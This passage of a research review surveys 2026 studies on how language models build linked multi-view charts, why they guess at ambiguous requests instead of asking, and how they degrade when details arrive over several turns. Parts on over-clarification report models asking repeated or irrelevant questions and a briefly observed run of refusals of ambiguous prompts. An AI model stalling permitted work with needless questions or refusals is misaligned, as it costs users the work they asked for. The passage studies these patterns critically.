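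Participants gave Raiven significantly better ratings for efficiency and reducing debugging, and five of the seven preferred it overall. They found it no easier to use, and commonly complained that its questions could have been clearer. The ratings are only a rough guide because the study had seven participants.

### Charts that appear but do not respond

Linked charts are harder to build than separate ones because a link depends on the data behind both charts. Suppose a program adds up sales by region for one chart and by month for the other. The monthly table no longer has a region column, so clicking "North" on the first chart can't filter the second. Both charts still look right, and the program reports no error.

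In *Crystalis*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model succeeds at this kind of task. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, twelve tasks, each with two to six tables and a goal for the analysis. The prompt explained what a coordinated multi-view visualization is and asked for a dashboard with links between the views. Every chart rendered and every data step ran, but only 48% of the links worked, and only one dashboard in twelve was fully correct.

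This is fairly good evidence that the model can make several views when told to, since they appeared when the request explicitly required them. However, the model could not reliably connect them.

Deng and colleagues built their own system, also called Crystalis, to address that weakness. It plans the data steps first, then the charts, then the links. Before it builds a link, it checks that both tables contain the column the link needs and that the column means the same thing in each. If the column is missing, it traces the tables back to the original files, changes the earlier data step to keep the column, and reruns it. In the sales example, it would detect that the monthly table lacked regions and rebuild it with them.

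With the same Claude model, Crystalis got nine of the twelve dashboards fully right, and 82% of its links worked. It used about 280,000 tokens per task, compared with Claude Code's 783,000. Claude Code could run its code and fix whatever failed, which is probably why all its charts rendered, but a link that does nothing seldom produces an error message.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each system designed its own dashboards, so Claude Code may have attempted harder links. The 48% counts only links that its code tried to make, so links it left out don't count as failures. Each task ran only once, but the difference between nine dashboards and one is unlikely to be luck. Links were also the least reliable component for all five models that Deng and colleagues ran inside Crystalis. GPT-5.4 completed five of the twelve tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed six.

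*MV-Bench* separates appearance from behaviour differently. Zhao and colleagues converted dashboards from the business software Tableau into web pages and recombined their parts to get 1,048 examples, averaging 4.4 views each. The model receives a screenshot of the finished dashboard, the data and a description of the interactions, and has to write the code. The screenshot shows how many charts there should be, so the benchmark doesn't test how models handle vague requests.

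They tested five models on a subset of 103 dashboards. The best overall, Kimi K2.5, scored 75.45% for visual similarity, 21.71% for showing the right data values and 11.68% for working interactions, though its separate data scores for original and recombined dashboards imply a data average nearer 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 69.92%, 8.87% and 7.02% on the same measures. When the models received error messages and up to three more attempts, more of the programs ran, but Kimi's interaction score fell to 10.56%.

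The visual score averages four measures of resemblance, some of which compare pixels or overall impression. A page with the right layout can do well on those even if its bars are wrong, so the score does not mean that three quarters of the charts were right. Zhao and colleagues list missing views among the less frequent errors. More often, the charts were present but had invented or hard-coded values, or no interaction at all.

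They also name brushing and linking as the main bottleneck. In this technique, the user drags over part of one chart to highlight the same records in another. By their own count, only about 1% of the dashboards rely on it and 84% use simpler selection and highlighting, so it is hard to establish that it is the main bottleneck. The test also required models to write the links by hand in a general programming language, which is harder than declaring them in a language designed for charts. All the models in these comparisons have successors, which may well do better.

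### When the chart library decides

Some of the defaults in a chart come from the charting library. The model writes instructions for the library, which fills in any setting they omit. Han, McNutt and Isaacs (2026) looked for errors caused by these defaults in *Where LLMs Fail with Visualization DSLs*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus write 41 charts in each of ten chart languages, without documentation. Of 1,230 attempts, 964 produced an image, and 416 of those images passed all eleven checks.

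In one task, the prompt asked for a line chart of ferry passengers from Monday to Sunday. GPT-5 chose the right columns and colour but did not specify an order for the days, so Vega-Lite, the charting library, sorted them alphabetically: Friday, Monday, Saturday, Sunday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. The resulting line does not show how passenger numbers changed over the week. The mistake is easy to overlook in the code because it is an omission. Another chart had percentage labels that the prompt hadn't requested.

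The same could happen to the months in a sales chart unless the model asks the library for calendar order.

Defaults can still be wrong when they are moved out of the model. Raiven's compiler chooses colours, bin sizes and other unstated details by fixed rules, so they don't vary from run to run. In one output it sorted time steps alphabetically, putting t10 to t19 between t1 and t2. A person who looked at the data would have noticed, but Raiven's model receives only column names and the compiler does not interpret the labels. When a fixed default is wrong, it is wrong in the same way each time, which makes the error easier to find and correct.

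Layouts with several panels add another difficulty, because the model has to divide the space without seeing the result. In some chart languages, it must separately set the width of each panel, the gaps between panels and the room for titles and legends. Han and colleagues found panels cut off at the edge, grids that ran off the page and legends printed over titles. They suggest that chart languages should allocate this space themselves, so the model only has to specify one panel per region.

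The charting library Chart.js has no built-in way to make a set of matching panels, so when a prompt called for one panel per district, Gemini put all the bars into a single chart with gaps between the districts. Han and colleagues judged the result usable. A user who saw only the image might conclude that the model had missed the request for panels, when it was working around a limit of the library.

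These counts don't show how often everyday charts go wrong, because the researchers chose tasks with demanding constraints after simple requests proved too easy. One of the ten languages was so new that none of the models had learned its syntax, and all 123 attempts in it failed.

### Several angles of one object

A request to see a scan or 3D model can also leave unclear how many angles the user wants. Doctors often look at a scan in three planes, from above, from the front and from the side. Under Raiven's rules, a user gets all three by asking for "triplanar" or "three slices", or by naming the planes. A user who typed "show me a slice of the head scan" would get one slice, but "show me the head from every side" contains none of the listed terms, so the result would depend on whether the model treated it as a request for all three planes.

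General-purpose models gave erratic results even when the prompt named every angle. One prompt requested the three standard planes and a 3D surface. ChatGPT and Claude each scored 0.60, the score an empty frame would get, and Gemini scored zero. Another prompt requested a volume rendering and, in a second view, a slice at an oblique angle. Gemini got full marks, and ChatGPT and Claude scored zero. Each model had only one attempt at each prompt, so these differences are weak evidence of which is better.

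None of this applies directly to image generators, which produce a picture without writing chart code. A person who asks one for "a picture of this chair" may want several views too, such as the front, side and back. Chart code draws every panel from the same data, but an image generator has to keep the chair's shape and colour consistent across panels. It could correctly infer that the user wanted three angles and still fail to draw the same chair in each.

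### Vague requests that produced too many views

The study of genome charts by van den Brandt and colleagues suggests that models don't simply default to one view. If they did, vaguer requests should give fewer views, but the study suggests the opposite. Genome charts usually consist of tracks, which are strips of data lined up along a chromosome, and researchers often combine many tracks in linked views.

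The study used 53 existing designs, from single tracks to full genome browsers. For each one there were three requests:

- a complete request, which specified the data and the charts;
- a vague request, which left out some of the data references or the form of the chart;
- a request that stated only a goal for the analysis.

That made 159 requests. GPT-5.4 handled each one three times under each of six set-ups, for 2,862 runs. The simplest set-up was a single attempt with the documentation for Gosling, a language for genome charts. Another split the work into three fixed steps. In the other four, one or more agents looked at the rendered chart and revised it. When the request was vague or stated only a goal, a simulated user who knew the intended design could answer questions.

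One of the researchers inspected 45% of the single-attempt outputs by hand. When the request stated only a goal, the model tended to split tracks into separate views that an expert would have merged, such as one for gene names and another for the genes themselves. Vague requests often led it to show the same quantity twice, as both the height and the colour of a bar. It also added unrequested tracks and pop-up labels. Van den Brandt and colleagues suggest that uncertainty leads the model to cover more possibilities.

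The pattern for links was the opposite of the pattern for views. In the great majority of inspected outputs, the brush for selecting part of a chart was missing or didn't work. On one complex design, the agents usually included the brush when the request was complete, and were more likely than the simpler set-ups to include it when the request was vague. They left it out when the request stated only a goal. This result comes from a single design, but it is consistent with the results from *Crystalis* and *MV-Bench*. If the sales request followed the same pattern, the manager would get two or more charts, but clicking on a region would do nothing.

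These observations come from reading outputs, and the paper gives no count of how often the model made too many views. Some complex outputs had too few views because the model omitted a track or an error stopped one from rendering. The scores from the full set of runs don't establish how common these problems were. An LLM judge rated quality from 1 to 5, and a program measured how closely each design matched the original, but the two scores had a correlation of only 0.001, and no expert checked the judge.

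Revising helped a little. Agents that could see their own charts scored about 0.2 points higher than a single attempt, while the three fixed steps scored 1.2 points lower. Extra agents and a separate reviewer raised the cost from $3.28 to as much as $4.98 per run without improving quality. Revising helped about as much with complete requests as with vague ones, so seeing the finished chart did not especially help the agents work out what the user had left unsaid.

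One guess is that a model's default depends on what is usual for the material, which would explain why the same sort of model gives too many views of genome data and too few of sales data. A genome browser with only one track would be unusual, and the genome prompt also contained the documentation for a language made for combining tracks and views. A spreadsheet and the words "show me" don't suggest that several views are wanted.

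A direct omission test would remove only the words that ask for several views, and none of the five studies does this. Van den Brandt and colleagues come closest, since their three requests share one intended design, but the vaguer versions also omit the names of datasets and chart types. The evidence that models default to a single view is therefore indirect: test sets made up mostly of single charts, an untested suggestion about training data, and the fact that models produce several views when a prompt asks for them.

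Such a test would not be hard to run. A researcher could take a hundred requests from people who wanted two charts and send a model four versions of each, one with no added phrase and the others with "as two charts", "on a dashboard" or "side by side". A script could count the charts in each output. Comparing the three phrases would also show whether "dashboard" works as a trigger word or whether any mention of two views has the same effect. The researcher should also show the requests without the added phrases to a group of analysts and ask how many charts they would draw. For "sales by region and over time", many would probably draw one.

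## Why models guess instead of asking

A model that can't tell whether a manager wants one chart or two could ask, but models rarely do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models miss the ambiguity or notice it and answer anyway. They sampled 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA benchmark, whose dataset, AmbigNQ, consists of annotated Google questions. Annotators had found several answers to 575 of the sampled questions and only one to the other 425. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

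### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

Ten models did two tasks with every question. In the first, they answered it, and a judge model recorded whether the reply contained a clarifying question. In the second, they read a definition of ambiguity and decided whether the question was ambiguous. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
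|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models detect when a question is ambiguous but don't indicate it.

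It is clear that the models rarely asked, but they were also worse at recognizing ambiguity than the paper's title suggests. Most of them called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B applied that label to clear questions almost as often as to ambiguous ones, so its judgments were nearly useless for telling them apart. The best of the ten models reached a balanced accuracy of 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o called 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although annotators had written them to have only one reading. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B, two of the models that asked most often, asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

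Some of the errors are probably in the labels. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, object that AmbigQA counts "Who took control of the Italian government in 1922?" as ambiguous because its answers include both Mussolini and the Fascists, even though one sentence can cover both. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, found enough annotation errors that they compiled a cleaner set of 100 questions.

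The set-up may also have discouraged questions, since the models were told to answer directly in the first task. When they were given relevant Wikipedia passages, their answers became more accurate but they asked even less often, down from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The passages contain no information about which reading the user meant. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable.

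Models asked much more often in a later experiment. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the referent, the person or thing a question is about, from factual prompts. Five models asked for clarification or refused on 33.7% of these prompts, with little difference between models. They tried to answer the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% when the prompt was complete. A missing referent is presumably easier to notice than a second film of the same name, so the higher rate of asking may reflect the prompts as much as the models.

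### When the model knows only one reading

A model can also guess because it doesn't identify more than one interpretation of the prompt. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a model has information about only one of the films, it has only one answer to give.

They call the full set of valid answers W(x) and the subset that a given model can reliably produce M(x). Their rule for responding depends only on M(x). The model should abstain if M(x) is empty, answer if it contains one answer, and ask for clarification if it contains several. To estimate M(x), they have the model list possible answers, write a precise question for each one, and answer that question several times. They keep an answer in the set only if the model gives it repeatedly.

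On AmbigQA, larger models produced more of the valid answers, but even the best fell well short of listing them all. Stating the rule for when to answer, ask or abstain in the prompt, without first listing the valid answers, made little difference to how well models chose among the three.

The middle case of the rule is questionable. If a user means the 2016 film and the model knows only the 1967 one, under the rule the model should answer "Sterling Holloway", which is wrong for that user. A model could recognise that two films exist without knowing both casts, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M(x) leaves out readings of this kind. Missing knowledge also explains little about the sales request, because a capable model can draw either layout.

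### A simulated user with fixed preferences

Dutta and colleagues followed whole conversations between a model and a simulated user, because counting clarifying questions doesn't show whether they were useful. As before, P is the set of preferences that leaves a request with one correct output, and each preference settles a different point.

At each turn, the model either proposes a solution or asks a question, and the simulated user replies from P alone:

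- If the solution violates any preferences, the reply states those preferences and no others.
- If the model asks about a preference in P, the reply states that preference.
- If the model asks about anything else, the reply tells it to use its best judgement.

The conversation ends when the solution satisfies P or after ten turns. These restrictions stop the simulated user from inventing preferences or giving hints. When Dutta and colleagues instead let GPT-5 write the simulated user's replies freely, the simulated user departed from the preferences 5.3% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the restricted version.

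They then count three signs of likely dissatisfaction. Let A(t, p) be 1 if the user states preference p at turn t, and Q(t, p) be 1 if the model asks about p at turn t. Both are otherwise 0.

**Incorrect assumptions** are preferences that the user has to state without being asked:

Σₜ Σ_{p in P} A(t, p) · (1 − Q(t, p)).

**Repeating clarifications** are questions about something the model has already asked or the user has already settled:

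Σₜ Σ_p Q(t, p) · [p came up before turn t],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

**Irrelevant clarifications** are questions about anything outside P, with a smaller penalty early in the conversation:

Σₜ Σ_{p not in P} Q(t, p) / I^(1 − r(t)/|P|).

Here, I is the number of sensible readings of the request, |P| is the number of preferences, and r(t) is the number of those preferences that the user has stated or the model has got right by turn t.

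Suppose the manager types "Show me sales by region and over time" and wants two linked charts that cover the last twelve months. The prompt doesn't specify the layout or the period, so P has two members. With three possible layouts and three possible periods, I is 3 × 3 = 9.

The model first asks whether the manager prefers lines or bars. The manager doesn't mind, so the question is irrelevant, but the penalty is only 1/9, or 0.11, because nothing has been settled yet. If the model had asked this after settling the period, the penalty would have been 1/√9, or 0.33. Next it asks about the period and learns that the manager wants twelve months, which carries no penalty. It then asks whether the manager is sure about the twelve months, which counts as one repeat. When it draws a single combined chart, the manager has to object that there should be two linked charts, which counts as one incorrect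 assumption. The second chart, in the fifth turn, is right.

Another model might immediately draw one chart of all three years. The manager would correct both points in one message, and the second attempt would be right. Many managers would prefer this model because it needs two turns instead of five, even though it makes two incorrect assumptions instead of one.

### What happened when GPT-5.4 was told to ask

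Dutta and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with several sets of instructions. One gave no guidance about ambiguity, while another warned the model that requests would be ambiguous and told it to clarify everything and assume nothing. A conversation is clean if it contains none of the three errors.

| Benchmark and instructions | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Turns | Clean conversations |
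|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, no guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| AmbigQA, always clarify | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| AmbigQA, optimised prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39.5% |
| nvBench 2.0, no guidance | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.83 | 19.9% |
| nvBench 2.0, always clarify | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 29.6% |
| nvBench 2.0, optimised prompt | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 2.05 | 32.0% |

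On AmbigQA, telling the model to clarify cut incorrect assumptions by about two thirds, but the model asked so many repeated and irrelevant questions that fewer conversations were clean. Accuracy also fell, from 63.5% to 59.8%. In a typical failure, the user settled a point and the model then asked about finer details of it. The model also asked users to confirm things it had already understood. Results were worse on Ambrosia, a benchmark of database requests, where clean conversations fell from 36.0% to 17.4%.

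The optimised prompt came from an automated review of 600 conversations, half of them with no guidance and half with the order to clarify. An AI coding tool looked for recurring mistakes and wrote rules against them. Dutta and colleagues then repeated the process with the conversations in reverse order and kept only the rules that appeared both times. The eight that survived tell the model, among other things, to:

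- ask only about genuine ambiguities, and follow well-established conventions without asking;
- treat each answer from the user as final;
- ask when a less common reading is possible, and not silently choose the best-known one;
- put all its questions into one turn.

Two other methods had little effect on AmbigQA, where the share of clean conversations stayed at about 30%. In one, the model asked itself whether a follow-up question was needed. In the other, it sampled eight possible intentions and asked the user a question only if they varied enough.

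Asking helped on nvBench 2.0, the chart benchmark with 747 ambiguous requests. Dutta and colleagues point out that the table limits what a chart request can mean, whereas a general-knowledge question can be interpreted in many ways. Once the model has asked which column goes on which axis, it has little left to ask. The optimised prompt scored only 2.4 points higher than the direct instruction to clarify, which is within the normal variation between runs.

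The test's design offers a second explanation. It turns 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading, and weights every reading equally. A model that always answers immediately can pick only one reading per question, so its first answer can be right in at most 1,142 conversations, or 31.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 31.8% without guidance, so its guesses were about as good as possible. On nvBench 2.0 the same limit is 33.2%, but GPT-5.4 reached only 19.9%. Many of its first charts evidently matched none of the listed readings, which left more room for clarifying questions to improve its score.

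Weighting each reading equally also makes guessing look worse than it is in practice. If eight users in ten mean the common reading, a model that assumes that reading will satisfy all eight, but this test would count it as successful in only a half or a third of conversations. Every request in the test is ambiguous, and the optimised prompt tells the model this, so the results don't show how often that prompt would lead the model to question a clear request.

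### Over-compliance, and a finding that disappeared

*A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) measured over-compliance, which is how often models give a substantive answer when they should have asked, refused or deferred. Four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, responded to 400 underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts under two system prompts, giving 3,200 responses. Over-compliance ranged from 58.0% to 98.8% across the models. A short instruction to seek clarification reduced it only for GPT-4.1-mini.

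The first analysis also found that Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other models, refused a run of ambiguous prompts. Gupta later repeated the experiment with a separate session for every prompt, three runs of each and more human checking. Over-compliance was still pervasive, but the run of refusals disappeared. Giving the model one prompt after another in the same session had caused it.

The headline rates cover nonsensical and contradictory prompts as well as those with missing details, so they don't measure how often models guess at an ordinary vague request. The weak effect of the instruction also seems to conflict with GPT-5.4's strong response when Dutta and colleagues told it to clarify, but the two studies used different models and instructions. Dutta and colleagues told the model that every request was ambiguous and forbade assumptions, while Gupta describes a minimal instruction.

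### Code agents that ask one thing at a time

Guessing is especially harmful in programming, where a small misunderstanding can make the whole program fail its tests. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) had GPT-4o write three flawed versions of each of 750 programming problems, which gave 2,250 tasks. One version omitted the goal, another omitted technical constraints, and the third replaced a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Three senior engineers reviewed the results.

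In a side experiment, GPT-4o solved 89.0% of clarified problems and 8.9% of those made unclear by rewriting. Vague terms lowered the score most, to 6.7%. The percentages correspond to 164 problems, the size of HumanEval, an older set of short exercises that supplied part of the benchmark. The gap is large mainly because the rewriting removed so much, and a programming exercise without its goal is close to unsolvable, even for a person.

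The main experiment tested how well eleven coding agents asked clarifying questions. A scripted user answered, and the researchers measured the share of missing constraints each agent recovered and the average number of turns it took. Because the agents' instructions encouraged questions, the experiment doesn't show whether they would ask unprompted.

| Agent | Missing constraints recovered | Average turn of recovery | Combined score |
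|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 64.0% | 1.65 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 | 0.29 |

The average turn counts only the constraints an agent recovered, so an agent that gives up early can look efficient, as Aider does here. The combined score corrects for this by giving missed constraints a zero. A constraint recovered at turn t scores 1/log₂(t + 1), which is 1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

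Li, Wu and Chang trace much of the difference to how agents group their questions. GPT5-Coder tended to ask about the data type and the sort order together. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the data type, waited for the reply, and only later found that it also needed the sort order. The optimised prompt for GPT-5.4 has a rule against asking in sequence like this.

### Why training favours an answer

The usual explanation for guessing is that raters reward it. In preference tuning, raters typically judge a reply without seeing what happens next, so a full answer looks more helpful than a clarifying question, even if the answer assumes too much. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposed this explanation and a remedy, judging a clarifying question by the answer it leads to.

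Suppose three people type "Who played Annie?", each thinking of a different version. A direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 1/3. If the model asks which version they mean and then answers all three correctly, asking scores 3/3, and training will favour it. If everyone means the same version, answering directly and asking both score 3/3. Training breaks ties in favour of the direct answer, so the model learns not to ask needlessly. It also learns to answer directly when it knows only one of the actresses, because asking would still satisfy only one person.

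The researchers trained three small models this way, using simulated users instead of raters. The new labels improved F1, which here measures how well the answers matched what each user expected, by 4% to 5% over standard preference labels. Models that could choose between asking and answering chose correctly 3% more often.

These gains are modest and only indirect evidence about the cause. They show that a model learns to ask better when its training labels take one more exchange into account. They don't show that real raters dislike questions, since no raters took part, and Zhang, Knox and Choi call their explanation speculation. Su and Cardie offer a similar explanation but don't test it. Instruction tuning probably also encourages guessing, because most of its examples pair a request with a finished answer. Benchmarks that score a single attempt probably do too, because they count a clarifying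 question as a failure.

### Training a model when to ask

Newer models may instead ask questions when they don't need to. He et al. tested whether models can tell an ambiguous question from one whose meaning the conversation has already made clear. In one of their examples, a user who has said "I work in the Northeast division" asks when the services of "this division" are available. The user can only mean the Northeast division, so asking which one would be a nuisance.

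| Model | Ambiguous, correctly flagged | Clear, correctly passed | Looks ambiguous but is clear, correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, no extra training | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, trained on the task | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol would have asked an unnecessary question in about half of the difficult clear cases and more than a quarter of the easy ones. The trained model has only 3 billion parameters but got 96.6% of all cases right. Removing the difficult clear cases from its training data sharply reduced its performance on borderline questions, so a model apparently needs examples of when not to ask. The comparison favours the trained model, because its training and test examples came from the same process. But a second trained model kept its lead on banking and telecommunications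 questions, which were not in its training data.

Labels of this kind need human reviewers. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, avoid them by using disagreement between models as a sign of ambiguity. Five models answer the same query, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the uncertainty is the entropy

E = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is 0 when all five agree. An entropy of 0.45 or more suggests that the query needs clarification. A separate model also judges whether the query is complete, and another settles any conflict between the two verdicts. To choose what to ask, the program tries several questions with simulated answers and keeps the one that reduces the entropy most.

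With five answers, a four-to-one split already gives an entropy of 0.50, so this threshold effectively tests whether any answer differs from the rest. A differing answer could just be wrong rather than a sign that the prompt is ambiguous. Leading models can also agree on an ambiguous prompt because they share the same defaults, which is a good reason for the separate check.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 10,000 examples made this way decided correctly whether to ask 81.9% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 55.7% for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training. On CLAMBER, a broader benchmark, it was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% for Qwen3-8B, so it was still wrong in about a third of cases. An earlier method that used about twelve times as many examples did roughly as well on both benchmarks.

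### Guess, ask or cover several readings

No fixed habit of asking suits everyone. A driver using a voice assistant can't listen to a long list, and someone at a desk may not want to wait for another exchange. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that takes the costs as part of its input. Its reward for a conversation is

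R = accuracy − α · (number of clarifying questions) − β · (words in the final answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. If a question would raise expected accuracy by δ, it is worth asking when α < δ. Adding m words to cover other readings is worthwhile when βm < δ.

One of their test questions is "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could mean the men's team or the women's. Suppose a clarifying question carries a penalty of 20, and covering both teams takes ten more words, each with a penalty of 1.5 in text or 5 by voice. These penalties are invented, and the scores leave out the length that all three replies share.

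| Situation | Guess | Ask | Give both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users equally likely to mean either team, text | 50 | 80 | **85** |
| Users equally likely to mean either team, voice | 50 | **80** | 50 |
| Nine in ten mean the men's team, text | **90** | 80 | 85 |

Berant and colleagues generated many conversations for each question and set of costs. They found the sequence of actions with the best average reward across all readings of the question, and trained the model on the best conversations that followed it. Without averaging, a lucky guess would look like good judgement. The trained model adapted to the costs, including ones it had not met in training, and its reward and accuracy both improved. Models that were only told the costs in the prompt failed to adjust, even when they reasoned about the costs first. However, Berant and colleagues, like Dutta and colleagues, treated all readings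 as equally likely, which overstates the benefit of asking when one reading is much more common.

Giving both answers is often the best reply to an ambiguous short factual question. When there are two or three options, as with a question about "the language that descended from Common Brittonic", He and colleagues recommend this approach. The reply can say that people in Wales still speak Welsh, that Breton survives in Brittany and that Cornish died out but has been revived, then ask which one the user meant. For four to eight options, they recommend listing only the names, and for more than eight, asking an open question. Giving every answer is less practical when each reading needs a separate program or a twenty-page report. Dutta and colleagues would count each extra answer as another assumption, which seems harsh when the reply tells the user what they wanted to know.

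### The case for guessing

Clarifying questions take the user's time, and many are pointless. When GPT-5.4 had to clarify everything in AmbigQA conversations, it asked an average of at least 0.91 irrelevant questions per conversation (this is a weighted count, and the weighting can only lower it) and repeated itself nearly twice. Without guidance, it usually guessed, accepted a correction if it was wrong, and finished in less than half as many turns with slightly better accuracy.

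Some questions are also hard to answer in advance. A manager may have no view on whether to use one chart or two until they see a chart. Showing the manager a first attempt is then a better way to find out what they want than offering a list of options.

The weakness in this argument is that the simulated user always notices a wrong guess and objects. A real user will notice one chart where they wanted two, but may well miss that a chart covers the calendar year instead of the financial year, or that an answer about Louisville refers only to the men's team. A guess is easy to correct only if the user can see it, so the model should state any assumption that isn't obvious from the output. The model must also apply the correction properly, which is less certain when details arrive over several turns.

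Guessing is harder to defend when the work is slow or can't be undone. A research agent might waste an hour studying the wrong population, and an email to the wrong customers can't be recalled. In both cases, a question that takes ten seconds to answer is worth asking, even if the model's guess is probably right.

When a manager types "Show me sales by region and over time", one more message is enough to correct a wrong guess. The model could draw the most likely chart, put the period in the title and offer in one sentence to split the chart into two linked ones. If the manager asks the model to send the chart to every regional director, the model should ask about the period first.

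## When missing details arrive over several turns

If a model guesses and the user then supplies the missing details, the model has to fit each one into work it has already begun. Laban and colleagues tested this by giving models the same tasks with every detail in one message or with the details spread over several. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers did 39% worse on average when the details were spread out.

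### One instruction in pieces

The researchers took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. The first shard states the overall goal, and each later one adds one detail. In a school maths problem, for example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later shards give the rates and the target.

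GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces of the instruction and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. Nobody tells the model under test that more details are coming. A program scores every full answer the model gives, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. The best answer counts, so the model has several chances here but only one when it gets the whole instruction at once.

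Splitting an instruction also rewords it, and the new wording could itself do harm. As a control, Laban and colleagues gave models all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
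|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summary of documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Every model did worse on every task except translation, and strong models lost about as large a share of their performance as weak ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they had it all at once. A new sentence doesn't change the earlier translation, but a new condition can change a whole database query. A manager should therefore have little trouble asking for a sales chart and then for an unrelated chart of staff numbers, but adding conditions to the sales chart is riskier.

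### Ability and reliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at a task, or that its results vary more from run to run. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and calculated two measures from the scores:

- **Aptitude** is the 90th percentile of the scores, which shows how well the model does in its best runs.
- **Unreliability** is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is the gap between its best and worst runs.

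Suppose a tester runs the sales request ten times and scores each result from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented.

| Set-up | Scores, in order | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All details at once | 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 92 | 100 | 20 |
| Spread out, model A | 60, 60, 70, 70, 70, 70, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 72 | 80 | 20 |
| Spread out, model B | 20, 20, 50, 60, 80, 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 72 | 100 | 80 |

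Both models average 72 when the details are spread over several turns. Model A never produces an excellent result, while model B often does but sometimes fails badly.

Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly lose reliability when details arrive over several turns. The models' aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

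The two measures don't separate ability from reliability as cleanly as this suggests, because answers to four of the six tasks are either right or wrong. On those tasks, any instruction with two to eight successes in ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model's chance of success fell from 100% to 60% on every instruction, its aptitude would not change. The result does show that a model that fails in one run will often succeed in another, which is a good reason to try again.

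### How the sales chart goes wrong

Suppose a manager types "Show me sales by region and over time", then adds three details in separate messages: there should be two charts, clicking a region should change the timeline, and the charts should cover only the last twelve months.

The model will probably draw a chart straight away. In four of the six tasks, models usually attempted a full answer in the first turn. In the other two, Python and maths, the timing varied. Conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This contrast may exaggerate the harm of answering early. A conversation stops at the first correct answer, so if the researchers measured progress against the turns that took place, every correct first attempt would fall in the last fifth.

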